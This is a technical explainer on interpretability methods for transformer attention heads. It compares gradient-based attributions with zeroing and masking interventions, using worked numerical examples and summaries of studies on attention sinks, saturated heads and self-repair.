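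Integrated gradients over the scores, starting with all scores at zero, has the same weakness. At the start, the head spreads its weight evenly and z is 0.67. The attributions add up to 0.83, the difference between 0.67 and the actual output, which is a more useful total than 0.61. For the scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the attributions are 0.85, −0.01 and 0. Adding 3 to every score leaves the weights along the path unchanged, but the attributions become about 2.2, −0.1 and −1.2.

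The method does work when it gives credit to components that contribute to a whole row of scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses it this way to explain the attention weight on a single token. At each step of the path, it takes what a component adds to that token's score and subtracts the weighted average of what the component adds to all the tokens' scores, using the attention at that step as the weights. A component that adds the same amount to every score gets zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, did something similar for classifiers. It subtracted the mean from a neuron's connections to the classes, so a neuron that raised every logit equally got no credit.

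AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, still uses the product at the scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that its softmax rule is exactly gradient times input. The rule gives each score the relevance s_j h_j, which also depends on the constant added to the scores. If all the scores are zero, every token gets zero relevance, even though the head still copies an equal share of each value. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) calls this equal weighting a "default behavior" of the softmax and suggests that it may be one source of error in the rule.

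### What a score-level heat map needs

One sound option is to show h_j alone, labelled as the change in z per unit of score. In the example, the map's values are 0.35, −0.10 and −0.25, and adding a constant to every score does not change them. Setting negative values to zero, as most weight-level methods do, would leave only the tokens with above-average values.

The other option is to multiply h_j by a specific change in the score. For example, if token j's score drops by 0.1 and the others stay the same, the estimated effect is −0.1 × h_j, or +0.01 for token 2. The estimate may be poor for large changes, because h_j changes as the weights move.

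A change taken from another run of the model needs more care because it can include a constant shared by every token. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors to alter its behaviour. Steering the input of an attention layer changes both the queries and the keys, and the change in each score has three parts. Only one part, the change in the query multiplied by the token's own key, can alter the weights, because the other two are the same for every token the query attends to. Multiplying each token's full score change by h_j would also give the tokens credit for those two parts. This credit cancels when the products are summed over all the tokens, so the estimate for the whole row is reliable but the separate numbers are not. Steering also adds the same vector to every value, and a shared component of this kind changes α_j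 g_j but not h_j.

### Does the weight gradient give credit to the wrong token?

The weight gradient g_j does not measure how z changes when the head attends more to token j, because the weights sum to one and any extra weight has to come from other tokens. Token 2's weight gradient is 1, but if its weight rises by 0.01 because its score rises, token 1 loses 0.00875, token 3 loses 0.00125, and z falls by about 0.006. If changes to several scores moved the 0.01 entirely from token 3, z would rise by 0.02.

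The product α_j g_j correctly describes what the head copied. If no other query uses the value v_j, the gradient with respect to v_j is α_j u, and multiplying it by v_j gives α_j u · v_j, which is the same product. It can therefore be read as value times gradient with the attention weights held fixed. Token 2's value did add 0.2 to the output, even though token 1's value was better.

A model can also change one token's contribution alone after the softmax. *Warranted Attention* (2026) proposes a component that does this by scaling each token's weighted value separately. It contrasts this with a gate on the scores, where lowering one token's score raises the weights of the others.

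The weight gradients, taken together, also give the correct change in z when the scores change. Under the linear readout assumption, the change in z is the sum of each weight's change times its g_j. The weight changes sum to zero, so a constant shared by all the g_j cancels. With weight gradients of 2 and 1, for instance, moving 0.01 of weight from token 1 to token 2 changes z by 0.01 × (1 − 2) = −0.01, and gradients of 5 and 4 would give the same result.

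## Which intervention does each gradient stand for?

People usually read a token's attribution as how much z would change if the token were removed. A token can be removed from one head in two ways. Zeroing its weight sets α_j to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. Masking its score sets s_j to minus infinity before the softmax, so the other weights grow until they sum to one again. With a linear readout, the exact drop in z from zeroing is the product α_j g_j, as in the heat maps, and the exact drop from masking is the score gradient h_j divided by 1 − α_j.

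### What each removal costs

Under a linear readout, the output is z = Σ_k α_k g_k, plus a constant for the rest of the model. Zeroing a weight deletes one term from this sum and changes nothing else:

loss from zeroing token j = α_j g_j

Masking takes exp(s_j) out of the softmax's total S. Since exp(s_j) = α_j S, the new total is (1 − α_j)S, and every remaining weight α_k becomes α_k / (1 − α_j). The head's contribution falls from ḡ to (ḡ − α_j g_j) / (1 − α_j), so

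loss from masking token j = ḡ − (ḡ − α_j g_j) / (1 − α_j) = α_j(g_j − ḡ) / (1 − α_j) = h_j / (1 − α_j)

For example, masking token 2 of the three-token head changes the weights from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.875, 0 and 0.125. The output rises from 1.5 to 1.625, a loss of −0.125.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after zeroing the weight | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Loss from zeroing, α_j g_j | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
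| Output after masking the score | 0.33 | 1.625 | 1.78 |
| Loss from masking, h_j / (1 − α_j) | 1.17 | −0.125 | −0.28 |
| Score gradient h_j | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The score gradient h_j has the same sign as the masking loss, because 1 − α_j is positive. It is smaller in magnitude, and the relative error grows with the token's weight. The masking loss is 1.1 times h_j for token 3 but 3.3 times h_j for token 1, so ranking tokens by h_j can give a different order from masking them one at a time. Dividing h_j by 1 − α_j corrects the error and needs only the weights, so the backward pass that produces g_j is enough to estimate the masking loss of every token in every head.

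The masking loss can also be written as

α_j g_j − α_j × (the others' average weight gradient)

The first term is the loss from zeroing, and the second is what the other tokens add when they receive the freed weight. For token 2, the difference is 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.625 = −0.125.

Zeroing losses add up over a group of tokens, so zeroing tokens 1 and 2 together gives a loss of 1.6, the sum of their separate losses. Masking losses don't add up this way. Masking both tokens leaves all the weight on token 3 and gives a loss of 2.5, although their separate masking losses sum to only 1.04.

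### Removing a contribution or removing access

Choosing between the weights and the scores therefore means choosing a causal question. Zeroing a token's weight removes what the head copied from that token, while masking its score also makes the head copy more from the other tokens. This is why token 2's value can add 0.2 to the output even though the output would have been 0.125 higher if the head had not been able to attend to it. Replacing a query or key with its value from another prompt also redistributes weight, because it acts through the softmax.

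Some papers describe masking as zeroing, so a reader has to check whether the remaining weights were rescaled. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) describes its masks as zeroing weights, implements them by setting scores to minus infinity, and shows that the two are equivalent once the remaining weights are rescaled. *Mask2Cause* (2026), a paper on finding causal links in time series, extends this equivalence to partial masks, which shrink a weight without removing it, and treats multiplying the weights by a mask without rescaling as a different operation.

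### The objection that the weights no longer sum to one

Zeroing token 1's weight leaves weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which no scores could produce because a softmax output always sums to one. The later layers then receive a vector unlike those they received in training, so the model's response may not reveal much about how the model normally works. This is why Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights in their removal tests.

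Masking token 1 removes its contribution, but the rescaling also raises the combined contribution of tokens 2 and 3 from 0.1 to 0.33. This increase has nothing to do with what the head copied from token 1. Zeroing token 1's weight leaves the other contributions unchanged, so the loss measures only token 1's value.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes a related argument for value zeroing, which replaces a token's value vector with zeros and keeps the queries, keys and weights. Deleting the token from the layer's input would instead change the queries and keys, and so give a different attention pattern from the one under study. The paper reports tests on BERT and two similar models, using sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of a hidden word. For example, in "The pictures of Martha [...] not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" makes the missing verb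 "do" rather than "does". Value zeroing gave the determining word more credit than the competing methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The results show that zeroing finds relevant tokens, but not that it finds them better than masking, which was not in the comparison.

Value zeroing answers only part of the objection. It keeps the weights summing to one, but the head's output is the same as if the weight had been zeroed, because α_j times a zero vector equals zero times v_j. If zeroing the weight gives the later layers an unusual input, so does value zeroing.

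A row with a missing weight may be less unusual than the objection implies. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in a network to zero during training, and *Not All Attention Is All You Need* (2021) notes that attention layers by default apply it to the weights after the softmax. With a dropout rate of 10%, the token with the highest weight loses it in about one training pass in ten. Models trained this way have often processed such rows, but this defence doesn't cover models trained without attention dropout.

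Masking can also put a model in an unfamiliar state. If a head has 0.99 of its weight on one token, masking that token multiplies every other weight by 100. The row still sums to one, but the head now copies at full strength from tokens it had almost ignored. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) ablates attention by blocking every token except the first and the current one, to try to keep the model working in a reasonable range.

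### Masking experiments on text models

Much of the evidence on what attention contributes to a prediction comes from interventions that keep the weights summing to one. In the 2019 debate about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions, some researchers permuted the weights or substituted different ones. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) summarises these experiments as showing that text classifiers often kept their accuracy and confidence, even when the new weights emphasised irrelevant words. Under a linear readout, moving weight between tokens has no effect when their weight gradients are equal, however large those gradients are. These tests therefore show that the prediction did not depend on how the weight was distributed, but every token could still have contributed to the prediction.

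Serrano and Smith also removed single items in hierarchical models, where the last attention layer usually weights ten or fewer sentences. When they removed the sentence with the highest weight and rescaled the remaining weights, the predicted class stayed the same for at least 84% of test documents on each of four datasets.

Their rescaling multiplies the document vector by 1 / (1 − α_j). With a linear classifier without constant terms, this would multiply every logit by the same factor, so the class with the highest logit would stay the same. A count of changed decisions can therefore hardly distinguish zeroing from masking, even though the logits and probabilities differ.

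In language models, the standard masking experiment is attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Their formula sets the scores between two positions to minus infinity, so the other weights grow, although they described the method as zeroing out that attention. They blocked the last position from attending to a group of tokens in every head, over a window of neighbouring layers (9 of 48 in GPT-2 and 5 of 28 in GPT-J). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly completed with "Apple".

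Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. The drops show that the last position needs access to these tokens at those layers, but not how much of each drop comes from the missing content and how much from the increased weight on everything else.

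That second part may be small in many heads. Language models often put a large share of their attention on the first token, whose value tends to be small. Suppose a head gives such a token a weight of 0.6 with a weight gradient of 0, a subject token 0.3 with a gradient of 2, and another token 0.1 with a gradient of 1. Zeroing the subject token lowers the output by 0.6, and masking it lowers the output by nearly as much, 0.56, because most of the freed weight goes to the first token, which adds nothing. Zeroing the first token leaves the output at 0.7, but masking it raises the output to 1.75.

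*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) applies the same kind of knockout to models that process both images and text. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies it to whole regions of a prompt and warns that the effect depends on the regions and layers selected. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses it to mask single connections and states that the removed attention moves to other connections. It blocks attention from the mention of a cultural identity to an earlier item associated with that identity. As a control, it blocks attention to the same item from the mention of an unassociated identity. If the two connections have similar weights, this control helps separate the effect of losing a particular token from the general effect of redistributing weight.

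### Zeroing and masking on the same token

In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran both interventions on π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. It produces 50 actions at a time by refining random noise in ten steps, and its action tokens attend to each other and to a prefix of image and text tokens. The prefix begins with a marker that is the same for every input. In 12 of the 18 layers, this marker received more attention than the image tokens or the text tokens. In every layer, its value vector was shorter than is typical for either group.

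They edited the marker in every layer and compared the resulting actions with those of the unedited model, starting from the same 15 states and the same noise. They also counted successes in 250 episodes on five simulated kitchen tasks:

| Edit to the first token | Median change in the actions | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Mask the score | 0.036 | 116 |
| Zero the value | 0.238 | 140 |
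| Use its value from another situation | 0.003 | 107 |

The change is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of actions. Two unedited runs that start from different noise differ by about 0.33, so zeroing had a large effect and masking a small one. Masking alone would suggest that the token hardly matters. Zeroing shows that its value does matter, but the value is nearly the same in every situation, so it works as a fixed bias.

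Zeroing also raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4), while the 3.6-point gain from masking could be chance. In a second run, the gain from zeroing was smaller, at 6 points. Zheng and colleagues don't know why removing the value helps and don't claim that it would help in other models.

One possible reason masking has a small effect is that the other tokens, with their increased weights, rebuild what the first token supplied. Zheng and colleagues tested this inside each layer with the queries, keys and values held fixed. Zeroing removes the token's contribution B. Masking also removes B but adds C, the freed weight times the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The resulting change, C − B, is the vector form of the two-term formula above. If the other tokens rebuilt the contribution, C would nearly equal B and the layer's output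 would hardly change.

The measurements showed the opposite. Masking changed the layer's output by 5.67 on average, and zeroing changed it by 2.96. These averages exclude queries with almost all their attention on the first token, which make up about half the queries in layer 1 but under 3% overall.

A larger change inside the layer therefore led to a smaller change in the actions. The linear readout assumption may have failed, since each change passes through more layers and several rounds of refinement. Alternatively, most of what masking added could have pointed in directions that barely affect the actions, because these figures measure the length of the change, while a linear readout depends only on the part along u. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

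The interventions agreed more closely on the first and last of the 50 action tokens, which together receive only 5.4% of the attention among the action tokens. Masking both gave 121 successes and zeroing both gave 120, compared with 113 for the unedited model in the same run. Success is a coarse measure, however. With the observations held fixed, zeroing shifted the robot's executed actions about twice as far as masking did.

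Image generators show a similar limit. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, intervened on the most-attended tokens of Stable Diffusion 3, using 553 prompts. In some runs they lowered these tokens' scores by varying amounts, up to a full mask, and in others they replaced the tokens' values with zeros, averages or mixtures. Neither intervention measurably changed how well the images matched the prompts, but the images did change. Masking the most-attended token altered them about six times as much as masking a random one, by a standard measure of perceptual difference. The two interventions may therefore seem to agree because the matching score doesn't measure such changes.

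### Deleting a score or exchanging two weights

A third option is to exchange the weights of two tokens after the softmax, so the row still sums to one and no other weight changes. With a linear readout, exchanging the weights of tokens j and k changes z by (α_k − α_j)(g_j − g_k), so the effect on token j depends on which token it is paired with. In the three-token head, exchanging token 2's weight with token 3's lowers z by 0.2, and exchanging it with token 1's lowers z by 0.5, whereas masking token 2 raises z by 0.125.

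Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, compared deletion and exchange in two object detectors, DETR and DINO. These models use vectors called object queries, which attend to each other and each propose one object. For each image, Zhang and Zhang chose an object and found the two queries that located it best. For deletion, they stopped the second-best query from attending to the best query in one layer by masking the score in every head. For exchange, they swapped the second-best query's weight on the best query with its weight on an unrelated query.

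They measured quality as the class score times the overlap with the true object, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 710 images per detector. Compared with a control that blocked the leader from a different query, deletion improved the runner-up's prediction by 0.096 in DETR and 0.037 in DINO. The average quality of the whole set of predictions fell by 0.006 in DETR and 0.009 in DINO. Deletion improved the runner-up's prediction more than exchange did, by 0.081 in DETR and 0.035 in DINO. These gaps are nearly as large as deletion's gains over the control, which suggests that exchange did little for that prediction.

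The comparison doesn't show that rescaling alone caused the gap. Zhang and Zhang paired each deletion with the exchange closest to it in weight change and in the size of the vector passed to the runner-up, but the two edits were not equally strong. The partner query's content and damage from deletion itself could also explain the difference. They then repeated the comparison on 128 images per detector from another dataset, this time recording the actual strength of each edit. Deletion and exchange gave similar results there, but deletion also failed the test for a detectable effect, so the similarity doesn't show that the two edits are interchangeable.

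## On which heads do the two disagree most?

Attention-times-gradient gives token j the attribution α_j g_j, and the score gradient h_j equals α_j g_j − α_j ḡ. The two differ by α_j ḡ, the token's attention weight times the average weight gradient. With a linear readout, ḡ is also what the head adds to the output z, so the two methods differ most on heads that add a lot to the output, and within such a head on the tokens with the most weight. The gaps sum to ḡ over a head's tokens, so two heads that add the same amount have the same total gap, but it can be concentrated on one token or spread over hundreds.

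The table covers four heads with a linear readout. The saturated head has weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The diffuse head gives ten tokens a weight of 0.1 each. The sink head puts 0.9 on a sink, a token that takes much of the weight but has a near-empty value. The last head ignores one token, giving it a weight of 0.001.

| Head | Token | α_j | g_j | α_j g_j | h_j | Loss from masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
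| Saturated | Top token | 0.98 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.039 | 1.96 |
| | Each of the other two | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Diffuse | One token | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | Each of the other nine | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.011 |
| Sink | Sink | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | −2.7 |
| | Other token | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Ignoring | Ignored token | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | Attended token | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | −0.002 | −2.0 |

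On the saturated head, both attributions for the top token are positive, but one is 50 times the other. On the diffuse head, they differ by a component that all ten tokens share, and on the sink head they differ in sign. They nearly agree on the ignored token, where both are close to zero, although a large enough rise in its score would double the head's output.

### Saturated heads

The top token supplies everything the saturated head adds, and masking it lowers the output by 1.96. The score gradient underestimates this drop by a factor of 1 / (1 − α_j), which is 50 at a weight of 0.98. The gradient is accurate for small changes; raising the top score by one unit raises the output by only about 0.025. But lowering that score by 5 cuts the weight from 0.98 to 0.25 and the output by 1.46, while the gradient predicts a drop of 0.20.

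Attention-times-gradient matches the masking loss exactly here because masking the top token moves its weight to the other two tokens, which have weight gradients of zero and so add nothing. If their weight gradients were 1.9 instead, the product for the top token would still be 1.96, but the masking loss would be only 0.098 and the score gradient would fall to 0.002. With these near-identical alternatives, the product overstates the masking loss by a factor of 20, and the score gradient still understates it by a factor of 50.

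Some heads are far more saturated than this example. *From Rigid to Dynamic* describes "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays below a threshold, such as 10⁻⁵, on every query. At an entropy that low, all the tokens but the top one share less than a millionth of the weight. The score gradient for the top token is then less than a millionth of its masking loss, and a heat map of h_j would be blank. But entropy doesn't show which token has the weight, so a rigid head could be attending to a word that matters or to a sink.

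Saturation also causes errors in practice. Kramár and colleagues compared the true effects of patching with gradient estimates of those effects in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Many keys and queries ranked high by true effect but low by estimate. Patching these often changed an attention weight substantially, which suggests that saturation caused the errors.

### Diffuse heads

In the diffuse head, the weight gradient is 1 for nine tokens and 2 for the tenth. Attention-times-gradient gives each of the nine a score of 0.1 and the tenth 0.2, for a total of 1.1. The gradient of 1 that all ten tokens share accounts for 1.0 of that total. On a heat map scaled to its maximum, the nine would appear at half brightness.

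The score gradient removes the shared part, leaving 0.09 for the unusual token and −0.01 for each of the others. These values are within about 10% of the masking losses because no single token has much weight. With n equally weighted tokens, the ratio of the masking loss to h_j is n / (n − 1), which approaches 1 as the head spreads its weight over more tokens.

A map of h_j therefore helps find what distinguishes one token from the rest, but it can't show that the head adds 1.1. Leaving out the shared part is reasonable if it is a fixed bias. But if all ten tokens carry the same information, the output depends on that information, and the score gradient removes most of the evidence for it.

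### Sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large share of attention but contributes little. In language models, sinks are typically the marker at the start of the text and some punctuation. In vision transformers, they are often background patches.

Attention-times-gradient gives the sink in the table 0, since the head copies nothing from it. Its score gradient is −0.27 because the sink takes weight from a token that would raise the output. Masking the sink moves all the weight to that token and raises the output from 0.3 to 3. If the sink's value helped slightly, with a weight gradient of 0.1, the two attributions would have opposite signs, 0.09 for attention-times-gradient and −0.26 for the score gradient.

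The sink's negative score gradient depends mainly on the other tokens and doesn't mean that the sink's content lowers the output. If the second token's weight gradient were −3 instead of 3, the sink's score gradient would be +0.27. A sink's score gradient is best read as showing whether the output would rise or fall if the head copied more from its other tokens.

Both gradients also become less informative as the sink takes more of the weight. Suppose the sink's weight is 0.999 and the other token's is 0.001. The sink's product is 0 and its score gradient is −0.003, but masking it raises the output by 3.0. The gradients reflect the head's current behavior, which is to do almost nothing, while masking shows what it would do if it could not use the sink.

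#### Why trained models have them

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight, but it can copy almost nothing by putting its weight on tokens whose values are close to zero. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) reports a head like this in BERT. It put almost all its weight on separator tokens, full stops and commas, whose values were small, so it left the model's vectors nearly unchanged.

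The score gradient explains how training can produce this pattern. Agarwal and colleagues note that gradient descent raises the scores of tokens that help more than the weighted average and lowers the others. When the available words would all make the prediction worse, the average is negative, so a token that adds nothing is better than average and its score rises. For example, if an empty token and a word each have a weight of 0.5, and their weight gradients are 0 and −1, the empty token's score gradient is +0.25. Bondarenko and colleagues add that finite scores never produce a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart.

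Sinks arise partly from training, but some tasks also can't be solved without one. Ran-Milo (2026) proves this in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, using a task where each sequence starts with a fixed marker and contains one trigger token among tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the starting marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

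The proof for one layer is by contradiction. Suppose a model with almost no error gives content tokens substantial weight at an ordinary position. The output there has to be zero, so the values of those tokens must be close to zero. But the model needs the same values at the trigger, where the output depends on what the tokens contain. The weight at ordinary positions therefore has to go to the starting marker, whose value can add nothing to the average. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some ordinary position.

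He also constructs a version of attention that solves the task with no weight on the marker. It replaces the softmax with ReLU, so the weights don't have to sum to one. When he trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens, the softmax model put a weight of nearly 1 on the marker at every ordinary position, and the ReLU model put nearly 0 on it.

The task is synthetic, but it resembles the behavior of heads that other researchers had found in trained models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. The same head can therefore be a sink head for one input and not for another, so the correct interpretation of its attributions depends on the input.

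Gates are another way to let a head add nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed multiplying the output of attention by a learned number between 0 and 1. Ran-Milo states that sinks do not appear in gated attention, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gate halved the largest values inside a model while the weight on the sink changed no more than it varies between training runs. A gated model may therefore still need the sink calculation, and the only way to find out is to measure its weights.

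#### Is a sink's value really empty?

Experiments on whole heads broadly support the idea that a sink head adds little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each head a sink score, the average weight that the first token receives from all positions. Removing high-scoring heads one at a time had minimal effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In deeper layers, removing a head with a higher score tended to have a smaller effect.

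Forcing such a head to attend elsewhere can be worse than removing it. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) took the weight that heads in Mistral-7B put on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. At the two layers he tested, this hurt the model more than zeroing the head's output. Masking wouldn't spread the weight evenly, but in both cases the head starts copying things it had left out. In the table, this raises z because the other token happens to help. In a trained model, the content that a head gives little weight may well do harm.

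There is also evidence that sinks do more than absorb weight. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measures how far each token's weighted value points in the direction of the head's output o. For a single head, this measure is α_j g_j with the gradient u replaced by o/‖o‖². It therefore shows what each token adds to the head's output, whether or not that output affects the prediction. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token often received much attention but contributed little by this measure. Its value pointed away from those of other tokens, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that it actively suppresses weak information from them.

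If they are right, a sink's weight gradient can be negative when the rest of the head helps. With a weight gradient of −0.2 instead of 0, the sink in the table would have a product of −0.18 and a score gradient of −0.29. Both would be negative, but still far from the masking effect, a rise of 2.88. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, also cites the argument that sinks encode global information that shapes the generated text. The first token's value also mattered in the robot-control model described earlier.

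The sign and size of an attention sink's weight gradient have to be measured, because even a short value vector may matter when multiplied by a weight of 0.9.

### Tokens that the head ignores

Both attributions contain the factor α_j, so both are close to zero for a token with a weight of 0.001. These small values correctly imply that removing the token would hardly change the output, but the head could still use the token if its score rose enough.

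The size of the required rise follows from the softmax. If the other scores stay fixed, raising token j's score by δ gives it the weight

new α_j = σ(ln(α_j / (1 − α_j)) + δ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic function. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this formula together with the quantity L = ln(1/α_j), a logarithmic distance between the token and a large share of the weight. Raising the score by L gives a weight of 1 / (2 − α_j), which is just over one half when α_j is small. For a weight of 0.001, L is ln 1000 = 6.9. For a weight of 0.01 it is 4.6, so each further factor of ten costs another 2.3 units of score.

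In the table, raising the ignored token's score by 6.9 would move its weight from 0.001 to 0.50 and the output from 1.0 to 2.0. Multiplying the score gradient by 6.9 gives a predicted output increase of only 0.014, about 70 times too small. Most of the change happens in a narrow range, between score increases of 3.9 and 9.9, where the token's weight goes from less than 5% to more than 95%.

In this two-token head, masking the attended token also reveals the ignored one, because all the weight moves to it and the output rises by 2.0. With more tokens, most of the freed weight would go to the remaining tokens with the highest scores, so masking one token might not reveal the ignored one.

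Researchers often learn a single direction in a model's internal vectors and patch only the part of the vector along it. Tanyel and Ayvaz needed the distance to explain why this can change the output more than replacing the entire vector with its value from the other prompt. One reason is that the learned patch can make a later head attend to a position that it ignores on the original prompt.

Suppose a is the gradient of the head's score with respect to the vector at that position, and Δ is the difference between the two prompts' vectors. To first order, replacing the whole vector changes the score by a · Δ, and patching along the best single direction changes it by ½(a · Δ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖), where ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If the difference between the prompts doesn't affect the head's score, a · Δ is zero and replacing the vector leaves the weight low. Patching along the learned direction can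 still raise the score by ½‖a‖‖Δ‖, and if that exceeds L by 3, the weight goes above 95%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate the effect of attention with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and a film review whose sentiment depends on an adjective and a verb. Replacing the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the effect of changing the whole input, while patching along a learned direction moved it by 86%. When they held all later attention weights at their original values, nearly all of this excess over whole-vector replacement disappeared. Across 18,221 locations in six small models, freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess but kept 90% of the summed effect of replacing whole vectors.

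The distance is more useful for explaining such effects than for predicting them. The formula for the new weight is exact, but the formula for the change in score is a first-order estimate that applies while Δ is small compared with the vector. The estimate also describes only the first layer that uses the patched vector. In the film review, no head in that layer raised its attention to the verb by more than 0.02, and the main rise came later. Tanyel and Ayvaz tried to predict where effects would run through attention by subtracting L from the largest estimated change in score, but this did no better than simple predictors such as the size of Δ or the existing attention weight.

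### How common each kind is

Oskin measured how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B distributed their attention weight over 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. On average, 60% of the weight went to sinks. The share peaked at 84% in layer 2 and was lowest, at 35% to 39%, in layers 0 and 13. His broad definition of sinks covers the starting marker, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any token that takes more than 5% of a passage's total attention. Some of these tokens may have values that matter, so 60% is probably too high for sinks in the strict sense.

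He also counted how often each head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks, as the sink head in the table does. The median head did so on 3.8% of queries. A quarter of heads did so on more than 22.6%, and another quarter on less than 0.4%. Most heads are therefore partial sink heads most of the time. If a single sink held the average 60%, masking it would multiply the other weights by 2.5, compared with 10 for a sink holding 90%.

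Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of the heads of widely used language models. This is compatible with the previous finding, since a token can have the highest weight in a head without having 90% of the total.

Diffuse heads are harder to count. Oskin describes 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse, meaning that they divide their weight between several kinds of target, such as the previous token or distant content words. A head could put nearly all its weight on one token for each query, and he would still call it diffuse if the kind of token varied. He also excludes sinks when calculating each kind's share of the weight. A head that gives 0.9 to a sink and spreads the other 0.1 over many words is saturated when measured by entropy but diffuse in how it uses its remaining weight.

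Neither these counts nor the entropy measurements include weight gradients. They show how often heads concentrate their weight, but not how often attention-times-gradient and the score gradient are misleading for individual predictions. Measuring that would require running the backward pass on the same heads and comparing both attributions with the masking losses.

In a long text, every head must give many tokens very little weight, because the attention weights for each query sum to one. At most 1,000 tokens can have a weight of 0.001 or more, so for a query at the end of a 2,048-token passage, at least 1,048 tokens have less. When the text fills Mistral-7B's full context of 32,768 tokens, at least 96% of them have less.

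## What if several attended tokens carry the same information?

When two attended tokens supply the same content, masking one of them moves its weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Earlier research used "self-repair" for cases where later parts of a model make up for a removed component, but here the compensation happens inside a single softmax. The score gradient also misses these tokens, because lowering one token's score shifts its weight to the other.

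Suppose a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and weight gradients of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1, and so is the attention-weighted average of the weight gradients, so every score gradient is zero. Masking token 1 gives token 2 all the weight, so the output stays at 1. Masking tokens 1 and 2 together leaves only token 3, and the output falls to 0.

A more realistic head, with no weight of exactly zero, has weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01:

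| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight α_j | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Weight gradient g_j | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention-times-gradient α_j g_j | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Score gradient h_j | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.010 |
| Loss from masking this token alone | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.010 |

Masking tokens 1 and 2 together costs 0.99, about 50 times the sum of their separate losses. Attention-times-gradient doesn't have this problem.

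The effect is this large only because the two tokens hold nearly all the weight. If two tokens have the same weight gradient and equal weights that sum to a, their joint masking loss is (1 − a/2) / (1 − a) times the sum of their separate masking losses. This ratio is 1.5 when a is 0.5, 5.5 when a is 0.9 and 50.5 when a is 0.99.

If we treat the two tokens as one token with a weight of 0.99, the example becomes an ordinary saturated head. Their score gradients add up to 0.0099, the same as the gradient for a single token with that weight. Self-repair is therefore saturation by a group of tokens, except that masking one member of the group does not reveal its importance, whereas masking the top token of an ordinary saturated head does.

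The error matters most for earlier layers. A component that makes token 1's key match the query is attributed through h_1, so its attribution is close to zero. A component that shapes the query affects both scores at once, but its attribution is computed through the same two small numbers.

### When the score gradients vanish

Edin and colleagues prove the general result that if all the tokens with substantial weight have about the same weight gradient, every score gradient is close to zero, however much the head adds to the output. The proof uses the pairwise form of the score gradient, which compares each token's weight gradient with those of its competitors. The comparison between two attended tokens nearly cancels because their weight gradients are nearly equal, and any comparison with an ignored token is multiplied by a weight near zero.

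The assumption concerns only the tokens' effect on the chosen logit z, so two tokens with very different values can satisfy it if both values raise z by the same amount per unit of weight. The same head could therefore show self-repair for one candidate word and not for another.

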